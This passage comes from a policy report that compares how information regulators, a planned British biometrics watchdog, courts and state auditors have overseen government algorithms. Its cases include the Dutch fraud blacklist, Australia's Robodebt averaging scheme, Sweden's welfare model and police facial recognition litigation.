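A second Dutch case suited information law better, because the harm came from the record itself. From November 2013 the tax administration kept a database of proven and suspected fraud, which staff consulted when they assessed tax returns and benefit claims. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) counted 244,273 people, including hundreds of children, and 30,000 business owners in it. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that the tax office had told staff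 to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud.

The regulator fined the minister €3.7 million in April 2022 for six breaches. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* gives the fine for each. The largest, €1 million, was for having no legal basis. Other breaches included keeping wrong and outdated entries, failing to define the purpose in advance, and waiting more than a year to ask the tax administration's own data protection officer for advice.

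The law addressed nearly everything wrong with the list, but again it was applied late. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021) recounts that *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the database in 2020. The tax administration switched it off that February, and the regulator published its findings 20 months later. By early 2022 the tax administration had written to about 200,000 of the people listed, had told about half of them why they were on the list, and was preparing a compensation scheme.

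### How Robodebt invented debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The Robodebt scheme instead used the total an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across fortnights.

A hypothetical claimant under simplified benefit rules has no work for the first half of the year and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports paying her A$26,000 for the year. Under the rules, she can earn A$200 a fortnight before her benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar.

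| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights, on benefit | Last 13 fortnights, in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$100 | None, because she did not claim |
| "Overpayment" | A$400 | None |

She owes nothing, but averaging gives her a debt of A$400 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. The 10 per cent "recovery fee" that the scheme could add would bring it to A$5,720. The method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

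Officials had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement. They had checked only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the claimant and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week. A claimant who did not reply, or who confirmed the yearly figure online, could receive a debt based on averages. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the official inquiry's account of how this worked. The department asked about earnings up to five years back, although it told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

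The scheme was also unlawful from the start, because the *Social Security Act* required assessments to use actual fortnightly income. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

### What the privacy commissioner examined

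The OAIC was well placed to notice the problem. The government had funded it to oversee the privacy side of the department's growing data matching from January 2016, before the online system opened. By the end of that year, the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts.

The privacy commissioner, Timothy Pilgrim, announced an audit at a Senate hearing in May 2017, according to Crikey's *Centrelink faces audit over automated debt notices* (2017). His office had waited for the Commonwealth Ombudsman to finish a separate investigation. The office visited the department in December 2017, sent a draft report in May 2018 and published the final version on 30 September 2019, three years after the national launch.

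OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2019) looked at only two of the 13 privacy principles, on the quality and correction of personal information. It describes averaging accurately, including the division by fortnights, and warns that the method might produce wrong debts for casual workers and contractors. It rates the risk of undetected errors as medium and recommends checks on the tax data and better staff training. It also recommends that the department explain averaging, the fault that made the whole scheme unlawful, in plain English on its website.

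The auditors also accepted the department's statement that it held no data on how often it used averaged income to set a debt. Yet the inquiry later drew its figure of 76 per cent from the department's own data, which dated from almost a year before the auditors' visit. The department may have meant the revised version of the system, but a regulator with power to demand documents could have pursued the question.

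Pilgrim did achieve something lasting with a new privacy code for federal agencies, which he announced at the same Senate hearing. The code made impact assessments compulsory for high-risk projects. The department had done none before launching the online system. The Australian Federal Police later broke the code when its officers tried Clearview AI without an assessment.

### What ended the scheme

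The Ombudsman reported in April 2017, more than two years before the OAIC, but departmental officials had misled his office. They first gave it a 2017 legal opinion that supported averaging and held back the 2014 advice. When his staff pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said the department had since fixed the problem. His eight recommendations were mainly about clearer letters and easier access to the online system. The OAIC then built on his flawed report and credited the department with the changes it had made in response.

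From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove them. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not rely on them, and the department could quietly accept each loss and keep using averaging.

Litigation eventually forced the government to act. In November 2019 it stopped relying on averaging alone, and days later the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that the debt of Deanna Amato, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, was unlawful. In May 2020 the government promised refunds, and then cut the remaining averaged debts to zero, according to an Ombudsman's report quoted by barnoldlaw (2021). A class action settled later that year.

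The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reported in July 2023. It put the OAIC among the checks that might have prevented the scheme from continuing but "did not or could not". The commission could compel evidence from ministers and senior officials. The first settlement with victims had not taken its findings into account, so the claimants went back to court. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, though the government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

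Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect these payments from tax and benefit income tests. But Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that financed the case had begun another round of litigation.

Reform has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including a single legal framework for automation in government services, with algorithms open to independent experts, and a statutory duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has since examined Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments, and found that it publishes only the dates and titles of its impact assessments. The agency also has not fully carried out the recommendations on data matching, according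 to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Cyber Daily reported in *Information commissioner urges improvement of transparency regarding automated decision making in government* (2026) that the OAIC published a report in January 2026 urging agencies to be more open about automated decisions.

### Where information law stops

Information law governs how an office handles data about people, and an office can handle data properly while carrying out an unlawful policy. Even if the Australian department had matched every record to the right person, stored it securely and explained averaging prominently on its website, the debts would still have been unlawful, since no privacy principle sets the rules for calculating a benefit. For the same reason, information law did not cover the Dutch all-or-nothing rule.

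The law covers group discrimination, but regulators struggle to detect it because they often start from individual complaints. If an office checks 2 per cent of Dutch claimants and 4 per cent of foreign ones, half of the foreign claimants it checks would have been checked at the Dutch rate anyway. Everyone checked receives the same letter, so a single file cannot show which half a claimant is in. Someone has to ask for the totals, and in the Dutch case the regulator did so only after a tip about the use of nationality.

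Exemptions for security and policing shield other systems from scrutiny. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets a police force set aside most data protection rules where national security requires it, along with the regulator's power to serve notices on the force. A minister's certificate is conclusive evidence of that need unless a tribunal quashes it. If a model wrongly links someone to terrorism, that person might therefore never learn of the error, and the regulator might have no power to order a correction.

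Legislators can also narrow the rules on automated decisions. British law used to prohibit an organisation from leaving a significant decision entirely to a computer, unless a contract required it, a law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. Since February 2026, the 2025 Act has allowed a public body to automate most such decisions if it tells people, lets them comment and contest the result, and offers human review. The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data such as health records, so it can still cover decisions about disability benefits.

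A safeguard that applied only to decisions made without human involvement might have missed most of the Robodebt scheme. The department wrote to people, invited them to correct their income and let them ask for a review. A consultant's review for the department found that staff intervened by hand in up to 97 per cent of cases.

### What the existing rules could have done

The best reply to this is that regulators had the rules they needed and did not use them. Neither case needed an AI law, because the Dutch regulator established discrimination through the ordinary duty to process data fairly, and the blacklist broke the rules on accuracy and purpose.

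The same reply applies to Robodebt. Australia's quality principle requires an agency to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate, having regard to the purpose of its use. An annual income total can be accurate for tax purposes but useless for working out what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Department staff told the OAIC that employers often entered the wrong employment dates, and that many of these errors did not affect annual tax. The errors did, however, greatly affect averaging. On that evidence, the OAIC could have found that the department was using inaccurate information to raise debts, and made a binding determination.

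The department would have answered that it had taken reasonable steps by asking people to check the figures. A regulator could reasonably have rejected that defence, because the department's own pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so it knew that most might never correct the figures. The regulator would have needed only to ask whether the income figure was true, without interpreting the *Social Security Act* in full.

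Even if this argument is right, the Dutch parents would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule, and the exemptions would remain. It also depends on the regulator being willing to rule quickly on a politically important system, against a department that says everything is in order.

### Sweden closes its case

In 2025 Sweden's data protection authority had an opportunity to rule on a machine learning system that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency had used to detect welfare fraud. The system chose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefit for days at home with a sick child. The agency's independent supervisor had concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected the finding. Its own data protection officer questioned the system's legality in 2020, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative journalism group that examined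 the system with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*.

The regulator, IMY, opened its case in June 2025, seven months after that investigation appeared. Its first letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the investigation. In September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) explains in a few lines that there was no cause to investigate further because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended.

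Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* credits the suspension to the regulator's intervention and the press. The timing supports this, since the agency switched the model off within about two months of the regulator's letter, after ignoring other critics for years. This helps parents claiming now more than a fine several years later would.

But the regulator did not decide whether the model had been lawful. Parents whom the model wrongly flagged therefore have no finding to use in court, and other Swedish agencies with similar models have no precedent to deter them. The agency itself could build a new model without knowing which features the law forbids. In 2021, by contrast, the regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview AI, even though officers had last used it 11 months earlier.

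In France, campaigners have gone to court instead. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to stop the family benefits agency from scoring claimants for risk. A court case can also take years, but the agency cannot count on ending it by switching off the model partway through, particularly if claimants seek compensation for harm the model has already caused.

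## Independence, resources and the case for a separate overseer

A regulator may fail to stop a harmful system because it lacks the legal powers, as Canada's privacy commissioner did when he could only ask the police to stop using Clearview AI. It may also have the powers but struggle to use them because it lacks money or specialists, or because the government it oversees chooses its head and can rewrite its law. New powers solve only the first problem, and a new body solves the second only if it has more expertise than the old one or is more independent of the government.

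Britain is a good place to separate the two, because the ICO can already compel an audit, order a police force to stop processing personal data, and fine a ministry.

### Money and specialists

The ICO is well funded by the standards of information regulators. Its income was £111.9 million in the year to March 2026, according to its *Financial Report* (2026). Nearly nine-tenths came from the annual fee that organisations pay for handling personal data. Ministers set the fee, but the government told Parliament that the office decides its own staffing (Parallel Parliament, *Information Commissioner's Office*).

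The ICO's freedom-of-information work, which helps outsiders find out about government AI, has less protection because ministers control the grant that pays for it. The ICO (2026) budgeted for a grant of £7.5 million in 2026-27, slightly less than it received the year before. Yet Local Government Lawyer reports that complaints about information requests rose by more than 40 per cent in 2025-26, to over 10,000.

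A shortage of money does not fully explain the ICO's restraint. When it began sorting complaints by harm, it said it had no extra resources to meet the demand. But it ended 2025-26 £5.5 million better off than it had budgeted. Its February 2026 accounts show a high vacancy rate early in the year, an underspend on staff and £0.9 million of government money returned. Part of the surplus came from unexpected fees and recovered fines, which a careful regulator would not use to hire permanent investigators because it may not receive that money again.

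The ICO planned to spend 11 per cent more on staff in 2026-27. Within a month it had cut that forecast by £3.5 million, the same amount it had cut from the fine income it expected to keep. If the two cuts are connected, some of its hiring depends on fines. Since it rarely fines public bodies, that would give it a small financial reason to prefer cases against companies.

Regulators are shorter of technical specialists than of money. In 2020 the browser company Brave found that only five of Europe's 28 national data protection authorities had more than ten technical specialists, and that about 3 per cent of the ICO's 680 staff worked on technology. Brave has a commercial interest in privacy and its figures are old, but later expansions started small. France's CNIL set up an AI department in January 2023 with five people. That month the Dutch regulator opened a unit to coordinate the oversight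 of algorithms, partly in response to the childcare benefits affair. Its budget was €1 million for the first year, due to rise to €3.6 million by 2026. Hungary's regulator, the NAIH, now has an AI Lab, whose first project is to anonymise the authority's own decisions, according to NAIH's *Report (Excerpts)* (2026). The project may teach staff a good deal about the technology, but it does not involve testing the systems ministries use.

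The ICO has openly acknowledged the limits of its expertise. In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), it said that data protection is "not well placed to address technical standards in isolation". Its police audits likewise left accuracy testing to others. It can now require reports from outside experts, which could fill much of that gap.

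Regulators can't easily borrow the capacity to carry out audits. The ICO published the findings of its facial recognition audits of seven police forces over about 15 months. At that pace, it would need more than seven years to reach all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, and many of them would have replaced their software by then.

### How a government weakens its regulator

Mexico abolished its information regulator, the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI), even though it had about as much legal protection as a regulator can have. The constitution guaranteed its autonomy, and the Senate chose its commissioners. But the governing party and its allies had enough votes to amend the constitution, and they did so in late 2024. INAI closed in March 2025, and most of its work passed to the Anti-Corruption and Good Government ministry,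 whose head the president appoints.

The government argued that the institute was expensive and duplicated what ministries could do. Mexicans can still request records and complain about misuse of their data, but they have lost a body willing to oppose the government. A ministry is very unlikely to challenge its own government's law in court, as the institute did. In 2021 Mexico ordered phone companies to collect biometric data from their customers for a national register. The institute challenged the law before the Supreme Court, which struck it down in April 2022. In July 2025, four months after the institute closed, Mexico enacted a national identity document that carries fingerprints and a photograph.

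At the end of 2011 Hungary's parliament abolished the office of the data protection commissioner, András Jóri, more than two years before his term was due to end, and replaced it with a new authority, the NAIH. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, because the threat of losing the job early could lead a regulator to obey the government. By then the NAIH's first president, Attila Péterfalvi, had been in office for two years. He still held the post in February 2026, when he signed the authority's annual report.

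In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament banned assemblies that breach the country's law against showing homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride. Parliament also let the police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, who can be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Well over 100,000 people marched that June anyway, and the police later said they would not pursue participants.

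In his introduction to the NAIH's report on 2025, Péterfalvi, the authority's president, writes that it paid particular attention to AI. The supervision he describes is a survey of how Hungarian banks use the technology. He does not mention the new police power, the Hungarian state's most contentious use of AI that year, though the authority may have advised on it or objected to it elsewhere.

Even a braver regulator would have had a difficult case, because parliament had given the police the legal basis that their Belgian and Austrian counterparts lacked. But EU police data rules allow officers to process biometric data only when "strictly necessary", and the regulator could still have asked whether identifying marchers to fine them met that test. Governments often escape regulators by changing the law, as the EU did when it rewrote Europol's rules after an order to delete data.

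A government can also weaken oversight by leaving a post empty, which doesn't require it to repeal a law or dismiss anyone, and which few people outside the field would notice. In 2023 Mexico's institute could not hold formal meetings for nearly five months because the Senate had not filled vacant seats. Britain has a separate Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who reviews police use of both technologies. The biometrics role was vacant for just under a year before William Webster took over in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. During that time Essex Police paused its cameras over possible bias.

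### Britain's planned biometrics watchdog

The British government has changed its mind about who should oversee police cameras. In 2022 it planned to remove "duplication" between the ICO and the surveillance camera commissioner. Fraser Sampson, then the commissioner, objected in *Professor Sampson praises government on a decent job* (2022) that many public concerns about state surveillance "are not data protection issues at all". He had a point, since someone who stays away from a protest because of a camera van is harmed even if the police process every facial image lawfully and delete it within a second.

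On 4 November 2026 the government took the opposite course and announced a new independent body for biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the body will consolidate and expand existing oversight roles, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Ministers will consult the body when they write a statutory code of practice for the police. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would put the plan into law, and the plan would apply to police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work.

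The first of the Home Office's two main reasons for a separate overseer is confusion. Its *Options assessment* (2025) lists seven kinds of body that share the oversight of police biometrics, from the ICO to local police and crime commissioners, and calls this arrangement fragmented and difficult to understand. The rules are also scattered across common law, several statutes, codes and police guidance.

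The second reason is the confidence of both the public and the police. The Home Office says that legal uncertainty holds police forces back from using facial recognition, and expects the new framework to increase its use. Clear rules can both protect the public and encourage the police. But the department wants more scanning, and has just paid £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. It also runs the border force, which would fall within the framework as originally proposed. If the Home Secretary appoints the head of the new body and sets its budget, the body will depend on a department it has to oversee. Scotland avoided this by having its parliament nominate the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and fund the office.

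The plan's sanctions also look weaker than the headlines suggested. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the watchdog could stop forces from using the technology. In extreme cases, the watchdog would pursue enforcement action, which could end in a court injunction. The ICO can already order a force to stop without going to court first, though an appeal normally suspends the order. The final bill may give the new body further powers, since the consultation asked about compliance notices.

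### What the ICO and the camera commissioner want

The ICO did not oppose the new body, and it accepted a merger of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner with the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic laboratories. But it disagreed that one body could perform every function. It pointed out that data protection law would still apply to every face the police scan.

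It feared that two regulators would give the police contradictory answers. A force might use software that met the new body's accuracy standard, for example, only for the ICO to find that scanning a particular street was not strictly necessary. Both could be right, and the force would cite the first verdict in its defence against the second. To prevent this, the ICO asked for:

- detailed rules in the legislation itself, so that every regulator works from the same text
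- a legal duty to consult the ICO on any code of practice
- formal agreements between the regulators on who does what
- independent testing of new technologies, for which the new body could set the requirements.

These requests are sensible, although any regulator would defend its own role against a rival. The ICO also warned that cutting back its role could lead the EU to withdraw Britain's "adequacy" status, the formal finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. British police depend on these data flows, so the risk of losing them gives the ICO some protection from its own government that Mexico's institute never had.

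If codes of practice are to carry the detail, the ICO would prefer ministers to write them, with Parliament's approval, because it thinks elected politicians should settle conflicts between policing and privacy. The principle is fair, and the government has adopted the part about ministers writing the codes. But this request is harder to accept than the ICO's others, because it leaves the drafting to the department with the strongest interest in a permissive code. Liberty, the human rights group, proposed in its consultation response that legislation should contain a short list of legitimate purposes and require independent authorisation for the most intrusive uses. A list in statute would also be harder for a later Home Secretary to loosen than a code.

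William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose post the new body would probably absorb, welcomed the plan. But he wrote in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that it lacked detail in key areas, including who would decide whether a use was acceptable, whether the body would have enough power to audit forces and make them comply, and whether its money and expertise would match its responsibilities.

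The Home Office's own estimates give Webster reason to worry about money. The low estimate for running the body is £2.2 million a year, the same as its two predecessors already cost combined (£0.65 million for the commissioner and £1.55 million for the Forensic Science Regulator). The high estimate is £7 million, a figure the Home Office took from the office that oversees surveillance warrants.

The low figure is about £51,000 for each police force in England and Wales, assuming the body spends nothing on inspecting laboratories. By the department's pay figures, that would fund about half of one mid-ranking official's post per force, and the high figure would fund about one and a half posts. Field tests like Cambridge's in Chelmsford would soon use up the smaller budget. The government has called these estimates rough, and it published them before it had settled the body's design.

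When the consultation opened in December 2025, the Home Office expected any new laws to take about two years to pass, according to Computer Weekly. The new body would then have to hire staff, and ministers would have to write the code. On that timetable, the ICO will remain the main regulator with binding powers over police facial recognition until at least 2028.

A biometrics watchdog would also not cover most government AI. It would have had no authority over Robodebt, the Dutch childcare risk model or a child protection worker's use of ChatGPT. The Robodebt inquiry suggested a body to audit automated decisions across government. That body would cover much more of the harm described so far, but it would need expertise in welfare, tax and immigration law as well as in software.

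### The EU's choice: use the regulators it has

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes many AI systems used by police and border authorities as "high-risk", which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Each country must give supervision of these systems either to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions of independence. A country can therefore set up a specialist overseer, but not inside the interior ministry. Germany's draft law proposed an independent chamber within the federal network agency.

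The role gives the supervisor new powers to demand the documentation and the data that developers used to train and test a system and, in limited circumstances, its source code. The supervisor can also see a confidential section of an EU database where police and border agencies must register high-risk systems. Regulators have learned of such systems mainly from journalists and leaks, so a searchable register, even a secret one, would change how they work.

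The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to find victims or missing people, prevent a serious and imminent threat, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need a national law that permits it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Attending a banned march is not one of the listed crimes. If the Hungarian police searched photographs of the march afterwards, however, they would be using a high-risk system rather than a banned one.

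An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for police, border and welfare systems, among others, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. A ministry that buys a system before the end of 2027 could have several years before the strictest rules apply to it.

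The EU's approach saves the cost of a new institution and avoids two regulators reaching different conclusions about the same camera. It also relies on whatever independence and staff the existing authority has. The Act requires member states to provide adequate resources and report on them to the European Commission every two years, but it sets no minimum. In Hungary, the NAIH is the body with the legal credentials for the job.

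### What a court can settle

Britain's best-known ruling on police AI came from a court case brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff. South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping in 2017, and probably again at a protest the next year. Represented by Liberty, he lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion. The rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist, which could include anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, and set no criteria for where to put the cameras. An interference with privacy must be "in accordance with the law", which requires published rules that prevent officials from acting arbitrarily. The judges held that the Data Protection Act was an important part of those rules but not enough alone. The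 impact assessment was also deficient, and the force had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex.

A regulator could have reached the last two findings, and the ICO took part in the case as an intervener. The first was a question of human rights law that only a court could settle. The ruling bound every police force in England and Wales, which an ICO audit does not do. But the police also learned from the ruling how to make their use lawful, and they expanded it once they had written better rules.

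Bridges did not win on every point. The court thought that the effect on someone whom the cameras scanned, and whose data was immediately deleted, was negligible, and that it carried no more weight because thousands of others were scanned too. A regulator is freer to consider the combined effect on a whole group, as Western Australia's did when it warned of "collective privacy harms".

The second case arose from an error in February 2024, when the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met that May. The Met admitted that parts of its policy were unclear and published a new one in September,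 though it had decided to review the policy two months before they sued. It paid Thompson a settlement, and he and Carlo redirected their challenge to the new policy.

The High Court upheld that policy on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The policy allowed live facial recognition for only three purposes. One was to police crime hotspots, which were areas 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or rise in crime, was in the top quarter for their part of London. The policy also linked many of the people on a watchlist to the types of crime in the area, and required officers to judge each deployment proportionate. The judges found that together these rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

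The judgment is narrower than a general finding that the Met's cameras are lawful. The claimants did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether it was. Their expert, Martin Utley of University College London, calculated that the hotspot rule could allow cameras across 85 per cent of the Met's area, or 62 per cent on a later estimate. The judges refused to admit his reports, because a rule can cover most of a city without being arbitrary. The Met's records also suggested that it had reused identical watchlists of more than 10,000 names in different places. The judges declined to decide this point because the claimants had not made it part of their case. They heard only a "thin" argument about race discrimination and could not accept it.

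An information regulator could take up all of these matters. It can choose its own questions, demand the watchlists, visit the control room and return a year later. It can do this without a claimant who can prove that the police scanned them. The urgent problems the Met audit found were in retrospective searches, which the case had not covered.

Courts can overrule a regulator on whether a police power has a proper legal basis, as happened to Hamburg's commissioner. They can also award compensation, which the ICO cannot, and the Home Office cannot cut a judge's budget in response to an unwelcome ruling. However, courts depend on people willing to sue, who may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. Cases can also be slow, and Thompson waited almost 26 months from the stop to the judgment.

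### Comparing the four

The remaining option is state auditors, who check public spending and performance on parliament's behalf and usually have a legal right to see a department's records. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in detail and found that six did not meet basic requirements. One of the six was a system for predicting where crimes would happen, which the police had not checked for bias. An auditor cannot order anyone to switch a system off, but it can examine the law, the software and the value for money together, including for systems that use no personal data. Ministers also find it awkward to ignore a report to parliament.

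The table uses British arrangements for the first three columns, and the entries for the new body describe a plan that may change.

| | Existing information regulator | New biometrics body | Court | State auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Can compel audits, order a halt and fine, but only under information law | Sets and checks standards for biometrics; injunction through a court in extreme cases | Binding rulings on any area of law, and compensation, but only on the points a claimant raises | Access to records and public reports; no orders |
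| Independence | Ministers cannot direct it, but they recommend its chair, set its main fee and can change its law | Depends on who appoints its head and sets its budget, which the plan leaves open | Strongest of the four | Strong where it answers to parliament |
| Expertise | Strong on data protection; limited in testing software | Potentially the best on accuracy and bias, if it can afford the staff | Strong on law; seldom hears expert evidence in judicial review | Strong on audit and management; has tested algorithms in the Netherlands |
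| Speed | Months for an audit, often years for a decision | Unlikely before 2028, then unknown | About two to three years from the incident in the two police cases | Usually months, on topics it chooses |
| Cost | £111.9 million in 2025-26 for all the ICO's work | £2.2 million to £7 million a year, by a rough official estimate | Falls on the parties, and a losing claimant may pay both sides | Extra staff time within an existing budget |
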